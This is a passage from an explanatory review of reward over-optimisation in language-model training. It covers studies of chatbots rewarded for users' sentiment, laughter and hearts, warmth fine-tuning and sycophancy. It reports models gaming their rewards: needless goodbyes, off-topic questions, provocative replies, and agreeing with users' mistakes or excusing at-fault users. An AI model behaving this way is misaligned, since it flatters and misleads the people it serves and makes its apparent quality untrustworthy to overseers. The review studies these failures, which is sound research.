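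Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation occurs even when there is no separate reward score to exploit. They trained summarisers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters by DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, the share of comparisons they won rose and then dropped. At low β, the policies were often at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. The decline was largest for the smallest model, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Similar patterns appeared in tests on Anthropic's assistant conversations.

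The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, but a curve of the best-of-*n* type did about equally well, so I would not make much of the logarithm. The rise and fall does recur, and Wang and colleagues also describe the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that comparisons don't determine how much probability a policy gives to unrated replies. For example, if one rater prefers reply A to reply B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated reply C, the training objective requires only that A and B be equally probable. A policy that gives each of them half of the probability satisfies it, but so does one that gives nearly all of the probability to C. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, so a policy can shift probability to a great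 many unrated ones. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences that were not in the comparison data.

### Retraining the reward model along the way

If a policy drifts beyond what its reward model knows, an obvious response is to collect new comparisons of its current replies, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same coefficients, the total gain is

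R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

The benefit over a single round is *bd* log *k*, so each round adds less than the one before, even under these generous assumptions. The second round adds 0.69*bd*, the third 0.41*bd* and the fourth 0.29*bd*.

Bai and colleagues had already used the approach, retraining roughly every week. To check that the benefit did not come merely from more data, they trained two assistants on equally large sets of comparisons. One set contained only replies from early models, and the other mixed in replies from later, more optimised ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

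In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tracked over-optimisation across four rounds of RLHF, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million. In the first round, gold scores collapsed below zero once the policy's divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation persisted in every setup they tried.

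Two choices mattered a good deal. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the original reference model every round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from over-optimisation. After over-optimising again in the second round, they did not recover in the third or fourth, partly because their replies varied too little to leave much to select from. However, restarting discards anything useful the policy learned in earlier rounds.

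### What a gold model cannot show

When the researchers drew 30,000 replies to the riddle about holes and water, the one the proxy scored highest described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this reply 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so true quality had gone up by the experiment's definition.

The gold model's mistakes are therefore treated as correct, and the proxies learn them from its labels. If the gold model overrates long or confident answers, a policy that becomes long-winded or overconfident looks like a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to transfer. Their gold model and proxies all shared the GPT-3 design, and models trained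 on much the same text are likely to share some blind spots. Aouad and colleagues took their proxies from a different model family than their gold model, which lessens the second problem but not the first. Both problems would make the measured peak come later than the one people would notice. The deliberate difference in size between the gold model and the proxies may make it come earlier, because a developer's real reward model need not be so much weaker than the standard it imitates.

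Even a simulated judge that agrees well with people can fail to reproduce over-optimisation and can rank methods wrongly. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on preferences from three sources: human raters, a varied pool of simulated raters with added noise, and GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. With the human raters and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed. With the single GPT-4 prompt they never fell, although it matched the majority view of human raters 68% of the time, slightly more often than another human did (66%). Dubois and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was too consistent. Its labels varied much less than those of people, who disagree with one another and with themselves, and that disagreement makes for a worse reward model. When GPT-4 with the single prompt was the judge, picking the best of 1,024 replies scored far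 above reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred reinforcement learning, which won 55% of comparisons against a fixed rival model, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024.

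## What happened when chatbots were rewarded for users' feelings?

Most reward models learn from hired raters or from other models that imitate them. A chatbot's users also show what they think of it when they laugh, send long or curt answers, stop replying, or tap a heart. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people who actually use the chatbot. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers at MIT and Meta tried three ways of using them to reward chatbots.

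### Sentiment, laughter and long conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 small chatbots online and logged 14,232 exchanges with users. They then computed rewards from the log by formula. For sentiment, they used a model trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suits a text, and gave happier emojis a higher weight. For laughter, they counted how often the user typed "ha". They also rewarded long messages from the user, long conversations, and shifts in the user's sentiment from negative to positive. The chatbot could earn the other two rewards by itself, by staying close to the meaning of the user's message and by asking questions, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark. All seven rewards had nearly equal weight in the total.

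The policy learned only from the log, because a chatbot that learns from live conversations with the public can pick up bad behaviour before anyone has checked it. Learning from a fixed log makes over-optimisation more likely. The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. The vocabulary had 20,000 words, but the log contained only a few of them at any given point in a conversation, so most of the estimates were guesses. The highest of many guesses is usually too high, and without live training the chatbot could not try the word and correct the estimate.

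Without a KL penalty, the policy asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. Its sentences were broken ("where did you say to me?"), but the reward for questions did not depend on whether the user could understand them. With a KL penalty, the replies became plausible and more polite and cheerful. One chatbot's answer to "hey, what's up?" included the phrase "so happy that you're not alone".

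Ninety paid workers talked to the finished chatbots and rated each one from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so totals could range from 5 to 35. The chatbot without the penalty scored 11.91, and the best one with it scored 14.67.

To find out which signals were useful, the researchers trained eight more chatbots, each with a KL penalty and a single reward. The one rewarded for users' positive sentiment did best, and the 2019 paper calls sentiment the most promising signal to learn from. But a footnote adds that reward training improved users' reactions without improving their ratings, compared with the reference model. The figures appeared a year later in a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). The sentiment chatbot had scored 15.40 and the reference model 18.59.

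The follow-up also reports a new test, with a simpler reference model, a log of 45,179 exchanges and 80 paid workers. This time the researchers computed 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for replies users had upvoted. Conversation length did not pass this check. The table gives the total ratings from both tests.

| Reward | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |
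| User's positive sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Chatbot asks questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| User writes more words | 13.70 | – |
| User's sentiment improves | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation lasts longer | 13.57 | – |
| User's upvotes and downvotes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User laughs | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Reply is close in meaning to user's message | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Reply shares words with user's message | – | 14.60 |
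| Chatbot avoids repetition | – | 15.48 |
| Chatbot's own positive sentiment | – | 12.05 |

Most of these totals have a margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the order of the rewards is uncertain. In the first test, for example, user sentiment's lead over asking questions could easily be due to chance. The reference model's lead over every reward-trained chatbot in that test is less likely to be. In the second test, its lead over the better reward-trained chatbots is within the margin of error, but none of them beat it.

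In the second test, the proxy and the ratings also moved in opposite directions. Jaques and colleagues combined users' reactions during the test conversations, such as positive sentiment and laughter, into a standardised score. Among the chatbots with a single reward, the one trained to sound positive itself had the best reactions (0.14) and the worst ratings. A chatbot trained on all the rewards together scored higher on reactions (0.25) but was rated only 11.30. The reference model scored −0.04 on reactions and had the highest rating of all. People may answer cheerful messages cheerfully whether or not they are enjoying the conversation. Jaques and colleagues applied a KL penalty to all of these reward-trained chatbots.

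The researchers attribute the poor ratings mainly to repetition. The reference model scored 4.05 on diversity, while the chatbot trained to sound positive scored 1.88. They suspect that, because the log was so small, the trained chatbots settled on the few kinds of conversation that had drawn good reactions. The chatbot rewarded for avoiding repetition had the best rating of the trained ones, which fits this explanation.

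The chatbots were weak by later standards. The second reference model had 76.6 million parameters and could take in only the last five messages. The raters were paid to keep talking, whereas ordinary users can leave when they are bored. In the second test, the researchers also chose when to stop training each chatbot by talking to several versions themselves. The ratings are therefore for the best versions they found, and longer training might have done more damage.

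### Choosing among twenty replies

Meta had far more data from BlenderBot, a chatbot it opened to the public in 2022. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million of its replies and the messages users sent back. They labelled each reply as good or bad according to what the user did next, for example whether the user answered at all, wrote at least 20 words, or wrote something joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. Then, without changing the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot model, they had it generate 20 replies to each message and kept the one the classifier scored highest.

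Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to check 200 replies of each kind for unwanted behaviour. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| User's next message, as rewarded | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
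| No reward (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Any message | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

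Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, and crowdworkers preferred the results. Rewarding replies for drawing any answer made controversial replies more common and brought no gain in preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies provoke the user into responding again. The classifier already gave ordinary BlenderBot replies an average score of 0.957 for drawing an answer, and selection raised this to 0.999. Since almost any sensible reply would have drawn an answer, selecting for a slightly higher score may have favoured replies that were hardest to ignore.

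Rewarding joy made the chatbot much less confrontational but no more sincere. GPT-3.5 checked whether each reply was deceitful, not genuine or not serious about the conversation. It flagged 45 of the 200 replies chosen for joy (22.5%) and 40 of the 200 ordinary ones (20%). That difference is well within chance, so there is no good evidence that rewarding joy made the chatbot less sincere. A developer who looked only at the friendlier tone would miss that sincerity had not improved.

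Most of the signals also led to more questions. Ordinary BlenderBot sought information in 32.5% of its replies, compared with 60% when it was rewarded for getting a positive or neutral answer of at least five words. Some of the extra questions were off topic. The researchers think the chatbot may ask slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user engaged. This is a much milder form of what the MIT chatbot did without a penalty.

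With 200 replies in each sample, the fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is larger than chance would usually produce, but the rise to 24.5% is borderline. GPT-3.5's labels for behaviour matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time, so they are probably accurate enough for such coarse comparisons. The preference result is limited by the instructions, which told crowdworkers to look for replies that were "sensible, engaging, and friendly", because friendliness is close to what the joy classifier rewards. The crowdworkers also judged one reply at a time and never talked to the chatbot, so they could not notice habits that become tiresome over a long conversation. Fewer controversial replies are not always an improvement, since avoiding them could prevent conversations about injustice or a bad day, as Pang and colleagues point out.

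### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues trained a model on users' reactions and released it to the public. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to loyalty. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's first-day reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who like a product may both tap hearts and come back.

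Users gave a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. To give the reward model enough examples, the researchers assembled a million replies, 10% of which had hearts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict from up to ten turns of conversation whether a reply had a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model should score the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Its scores hardly depended on reply length, which suggests it avoided the most common flaw in reward models, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

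The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted what users would do. They took ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot and had the reward model score each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta had tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95. But none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test could not show what would happen when a version was trained to do so.

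For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
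| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is solid, though it amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they had also been most common in the training data. The replies became more positive and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer.

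Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. The aggressive version's average score was 0.25 lower than the baseline's. By that formula, a rater would prefer a typical baseline reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss.

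Users often gave hearts as they were leaving, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Both heart-trained versions said "bye" more often than the baseline and ended their replies with follow-up questions only about half as often. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user said that the day was going badly, the baseline asked what was wrong, while the higher-scoring reply added that tough times are temporary, listed resources and left out the closing question. The aggressive version repeated its goodbyes mostly when the user's messages were unclear. The researchers did not see this repetition in the moderate version, although it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline.

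The reward model's predictions stayed fairly accurate under this optimisation pressure. Its average score for the aggressive version rose by about a third, and users gave that version 28% more hearts. Most of the gap between proxy score and true quality therefore came from the hearts themselves, which users give for reasons other than a good reply.

The hack also appeared although helpfulness and safety together had more than three times the weight of hearts, even in the aggressive version. One reason may be that each reward had its own set of prompts. When the policy was trained on the prompts for hearts, the helpfulness model apparently didn't score its responses, so a needless goodbye wasn't penalised. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version could optimise for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

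### Later work

Meta has since become more cautious about this kind of reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that models of such signals are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a policy can exploit them too easily. Users tended to give a thumbs-up around messages such as "have a good night", so it had the same bias towards endings as hearts. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often waited for the final answer before reacting. The researchers kept only the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, and used them to help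 choose examples for the model to imitate.

Version 12 of the chatbot characters was a failure. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But a second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, did so only 43.7% of the time, and people who used the characters talked to them 2.9% less. The replies also contained more emojis. Users' reactions were not the only cause, because the main reward in this project came from trained annotators. Since then the team has treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. It judges success by how much people use the characters, which is an imperfect measure of whether the conversations are good for them.

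*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Tencent to comfort simulated people instead of real users. Another language model played each person, with a personality and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score was the reward. The model's average rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional support, and rose less in everyday small talk, from 37.8 to 62.1. Versions that did not write out their reasoning before replying tended to drift towards stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you". The same language model played the people in training and, by default, in the tests, so the benchmark would not reveal a habit that pleased the simulator but annoyed real people.

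### How hard each study pushed

The mildest method, choosing the best of 20 replies, did the least harm. It moves the policy at most 2.05 nats from the reference model, by the best-of-*n* formula, and Pang and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred most of the results. The MIT chatbots trained without a penalty kept moving away from the reference model throughout training and soon stopped making sense. Those trained with a penalty stayed intelligible but became repetitive, and raters liked them no better than the reference model.

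The strength of optimisation in Meta's heart-trained models is harder to estimate. Han and colleagues used best-of-4, which is only 0.64 nats if done once, but they trained the policy on the winning replies and then sampled again from the updated policy. If a policy learned to reproduce its winners perfectly, two rounds would be equivalent to best-of-16 and five rounds to best-of-1,024. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. A KL penalty and the other two rewards kept the policy from moving as far as this arithmetic allows, but the training still left much more room for exploiting the reward than a single choice among 20 replies does.

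The studies also differ in other ways, including chatbot size, amount of data and who did the judging, so a ranking across them is weak evidence that strength of optimisation was the cause. Comparisons within each study are better evidence. Han and colleagues changed only the weight on hearts, and repeated goodbyes appeared at 0.3 but not at 0.1. In the MIT work, removing the penalty turned cheerful replies into broken questions. Pang and colleagues held the strength fixed and changed the signal. Their results suggest that gentle optimisation is not always safe, because choosing among 20 replies was probably enough to make the chatbot more provocative when the reward was for any answer at all.

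## Are emotional targets easier to exploit than others?

The chatbot that Meta trained to earn hearts learned to say goodbye needlessly, and the MIT chatbot trained to sound positive got good reactions but poor ratings. These cases are not enough to conclude that feelings are unusually bad to optimise, because BlenderBot also became more provocative when it was rewarded for getting any answer at all, a target unrelated to feelings.

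An emotional target might be easier to exploit for five reasons. The evidence for them is uneven, and some apply to anything developers measure through users' reactions.

### Tone is cheap to change

A chatbot can add a kind opening to a medical answer without changing the answer. If the reward rises with warmth, the opening increases it whether or not the answer is correct. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it is smallest for behaviour the reference model already shows often. Suppose the reference model opens warmly one time in ten. Making every opening warm adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.23 when β is 0.1. Learning to always give a correct answer that the reference model finds once in a thousand attempts would add 6.9 nats, a penalty of 0.69. If both changes raise the score equally, the warm opening gives a higher reward after the penalty.

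People seem to prefer warm replies. Arena's *Sentiment Control* analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question and choose the better answer. A language model classified the replies by tone, and very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That win rate equals a gap of 0.58 points under the Bradley–Terry formula, well above the penalty in the example. Adjusting the votes for tone, emojis, length and formatting moved the expressive Grok-3 down the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 up. The analysis is observational, so cheerful replies may have won partly because they were also better.

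### What warmth did to accuracy

Tone is easy to separate from content in a single reply but harder to separate in a trained model, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer while preserving the facts. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They tested the models on 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 about disinformation such as conspiracy theories.

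The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four tasks: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase across tasks and models was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. That is still a large change, because the warm versions made about 60% more errors than the original models.

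The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user, for example, mentioned a feeling or suggested a wrong answer. The gap between the warm and original models depended on the added sentence.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
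| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat asks whether it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had this control for only two models. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were always lower than the warm models' error rates, and statistically significantly so in 79% of the test conditions.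 Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of their higher error rates.

It is less clear that tone alone was responsible. The instructions told GPT-4o to reassure users and validate their feelings, as well as to use a friendly style, and validating the feelings of someone who is wrong goes some way towards agreeing with them.

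The models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating examples, so there was no proxy score to exploit. The experiment shows that training for warmth can reduce accuracy without any reward optimisation. This suggests that a reward for warmth could also reduce accuracy, even if the policy never found a flaw in the reward model.

### Users choose when to react

Hired raters must pick one of two replies, but users can leave a reply without a reaction, and nearly always do. At Meta, only about one reply in a thousand got a heart. The chance of a heart is the chance that the user reacts at all, multiplied by the chance that the reaction is a heart. Suppose users react to 0.2% of ordinary replies and 0.4% of farewells, because they have finished typing, and that half of the reactions are hearts in both cases. Farewells are then twice as likely to get a heart, although users don't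 like them any better. In Meta's training data, farewells also got hearts at twice the average rate.

This is a problem with voluntary reactions, whatever they express. Meta found the same bias towards endings in thumbs-up reactions, which users can give for a plain factual answer. A developer could avoid it by collecting a rating for every reply, though few users would tolerate that.

### Feeling better now and being better off later

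A comforting reply may do nothing for the problem that upset the user. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that standard preference training merges two aims, reducing distress and being useful. It proposes, but does not test, subtracting a penalty when a reply's emotional tone matches the user's too closely.

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring the problem. The researchers trained two small models against a reward model that was built from preferences between counselling replies and scored one reply at a time. A judge model's empathy rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 3.60 to 4.42 for the smaller model and from 3.75 to 4.62 for the larger one. But the replies also became more repetitive across turns. The researchers tracked ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, asking a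 question or giving advice. The chance that a tactic in one reply would reappear in the next rose from 51% to 65% for the smaller model and from 57% to 67% for the larger, compared with 27% for human supporters. In a separate analysis, users were somewhat less willing to return when a chatbot repeated its tactics more (correlation −0.29).

Longer replies may explain most of the rise in repetition. Average replies grew from about 70 words to 200, and the smaller model used 6.4 of the ten tactics per reply, up from 4.5. If it chose 6.4 tactics at random each time, about 64% of them would recur, which is almost exactly what Zhan and colleagues measured. They also generated each reply from the transcript of a human conversation, so no one had a whole conversation with the trained models. A good test would be to ask people how they were doing days or weeks later.

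### A reply can change what the reward measures

A user's mood can change with what a chatbot says, unlike a fact such as who is president of South Africa. A policy rewarded for the user's mood can improve it by solving their problem, by listening, or by saying something pleasant and untrue.

RLVER, Tencent's training with simulated people, is the most direct case, because the reward is the simulated person's final emotion score. After each reply, the language model playing the person reasons about how the reply would make that person feel, changes the score, and writes the next message to suit the new mood. The conversation ends when the person reaches their goal for it, when the score falls to zero, or after a set number of turns. Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because written reasoning accompanies every change, and they expected it to be harder to hack than an ordinary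 reward model, but the score still comes from one language model judging another's replies.

The average score rose, and the share of conversations that left the person in a very bad mood (a score below 10 out of 100) fell from 76% to 9%. The model's other abilities hardly changed. Its score went from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics, 26.7 to 28.0 in programming and 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions.

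Wang and colleagues looked for degenerate strategies and found few in the version of the model that reasoned before replying. Its score did not come from longer replies, and it used praise and empathy more often. Without the reasoning step, one of the two training algorithms became unstable, and the model's final score on a sample of 30 test cases was 56.7, compared with 79.7 with reasoning.

The simulated people were fairly easy to please. They reacted well to 52% of the supportive replies in a test set, and could respond well to general encouragement that ignored their goal. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator that reacted well to only 33%, but models trained on it did worse, even when the strict simulator scored them (44.7 compared with 59.6 for models with reasoning). The researchers suspect that the stricter simulator gave the policy too little positive feedback to learn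 from.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, in which simulated users manipulated the chatbot, escalated, and pressed for unconditional validation. The trained model still left them in a better mood than the base model did (0.963 compared with 0.761), but it was not measurably better at tracking what they felt. S K and colleagues limit this finding to one family of simulators and do not treat it as evidence about what the model understands.

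### The right response depends on the situation

A reward for positive wording favours the wrong reply in some conversations, however accurately it measures sentiment. Someone whose father has just died does not want a cheerful reply, and a doctor giving bad news should not make it sound good. Arena's voters prefer cheerful replies overall, but very negative replies still beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". The right response can also change within a conversation, so *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses criteria that vary by turn.

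Rewarding the user's reaction is more flexible than rewarding the chatbot's tone, since a grieving user can react badly to cheerfulness. But users want different things, and the policy often lacks information about what a particular user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, using RLVER's set-up. Of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, 66 feature a person who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, and 57 feature one who wants sincere praise. Zhang and colleagues class the people in these scenarios, 24.6% of the total, as seeking validation.

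The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. They then showed the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong and named no fault on their part.

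That figure stayed at 34 to 36% when training included no validation-seekers, and rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to their share. The policy could still tell at-fault posters from blameless ones, but it endorsed both groups more often, in effect lowering its standard for everybody. The rise was 11 points even for at-fault posters who added "Please be honest with me", compared with 13 for those who made no request.

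In further runs, the policy received each simulated user's goal during training. It then endorsed users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. The added context helped the policy give users what they wanted rather than the right answer.

### Bad behaviour without an emotional target

Much of the bad behaviour in this research came from non-emotional targets. Preference scores for answers to general questions produced padding. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), general preference rewards led to overlong answers and excessive caution. Aspects of style other than tone also sway voters. *Does style matter?* (2024), an earlier LMSYS analysis of Chatbot Arena, found that adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking.

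*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write dialogue like a person's, with a 3-billion-parameter language model as judge. The policy learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details for no reason, ask unnecessary questions, offer several alternative replies in parentheses and repeat recent turns word for word. Several of these habits also appeared in the chatbots that MIT and Meta trained on users' reactions. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of the policy's habits but introduced others. The same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the quality of the judge matters at least as much as what it is judging.

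Emotional rewards have also had good effects. Choosing BlenderBot's replies for joy made them less confrontational. In *Echo-N1* (2025), an ordinary reward model for empathetic dialogue led to severe reward hacking, while another design trained stably on the same kind of task. In the Reddit experiment, the emotion reward made the model more lenient only when the training population included users seeking validation.

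### Comparing targets at equal strength

A fair comparison would optimise emotional and non-emotional targets equally hard. The BlenderBot experiment did this at one mild setting, using a classifier to choose the best of 20 replies for each target. Crowdworkers liked the replies chosen for joy nearly as much as those chosen to get long answers, and more than those chosen to get any answer at all. This gives no sign that the emotional target was easier to exploit, but the experiment could not have revealed a weakness that appears only under heavy optimisation.

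Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing only the reward. They replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole dialogue from 1 to 10. The rating model was not given the user's hidden goal or any instruction about agreement. Models trained with 50% validation-seekers endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty more often than models trained with none, by 17.4 percentage points with the emotion reward and 13.1 with the general rating. With a second judge model, the differences were 20.8 and 18.4 points.

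Most of the effect remained without an explicit emotion score, and the emotional target was somewhat worse. However, the general rating was not independent of emotion. The rater could see how the user reacted during the dialogue, and its ratings correlated with the emotion score at 0.76. The researchers checked that the share of validation-seekers mattered at equal KL divergence, but they did not report the comparison between the two rewards at equal KL divergence. The comparison also covers only one kind of harm.

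No published study appears to have optimised for both emotional and non-emotional targets past the point where quality falls. To compare them, researchers could ask one group of raters which reply in each pair made them feel better and which explained things more clearly. They would then train a separate reward model on the answers to each question, using the same model size and amount of data. They would also need to match the models' accuracy on new pairs, if necessary by adding errors to the training data for the easier question. Otherwise the less accurate model might look easier to exploit for reasons unrelated to emotion.

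Best-of-*n* would then apply the same pressure to both at each value of *n*. Reinforcement learning could go further, but the researchers would have to compare policies at the same measured divergence rather than the same β, because a reward with a wider spread of scores pushes the policy harder. New raters would hold whole conversations with the resulting chatbots, including some about grief, good news and the raters' own mistakes, and separate tests would check factual accuracy. About 1,600 independent judgements for each target at each level of optimisation would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in win rates.

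If quality peaked earlier or fell further with the emotional target, that target would be easier to exploit. To find out why, the researchers could repeat the experiment but let some raters skip the question about feelings and require others to answer it, or ask it both immediately and a week later. If the difference between the targets disappeared when everyone had to answer, the cause would be selective reactions, which developers could correct for without giving up emotional feedback.

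## When does pleasing users turn into flattery or manipulation?

A chatbot can earn a good rating by solving the user's problem or by agreeing with the user's mistake. Agreeing with the mistake is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If the rating depends on what the user believes or does, the chatbot can also raise it by changing those beliefs or actions, and flattery then becomes manipulation. A thumbs-up looks the same in each case, so reward training can strengthen any of these behaviours.

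### How often agreement beats the truth

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how people and reward models judge replies to a user who is wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply convincing, they generated 4,096 versions for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

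The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the model favours agreement, because a bare correction is also less informative than a persuasive paragraph. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable replies. However, the researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true, and at the hardest level the agreeable reply outscored even the explained correction 45% of the time.

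Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access to check the claims. They were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so when they chose wrongly, they had been persuaded, not flattered. People who hold the misconception themselves would presumably be harder to convince.

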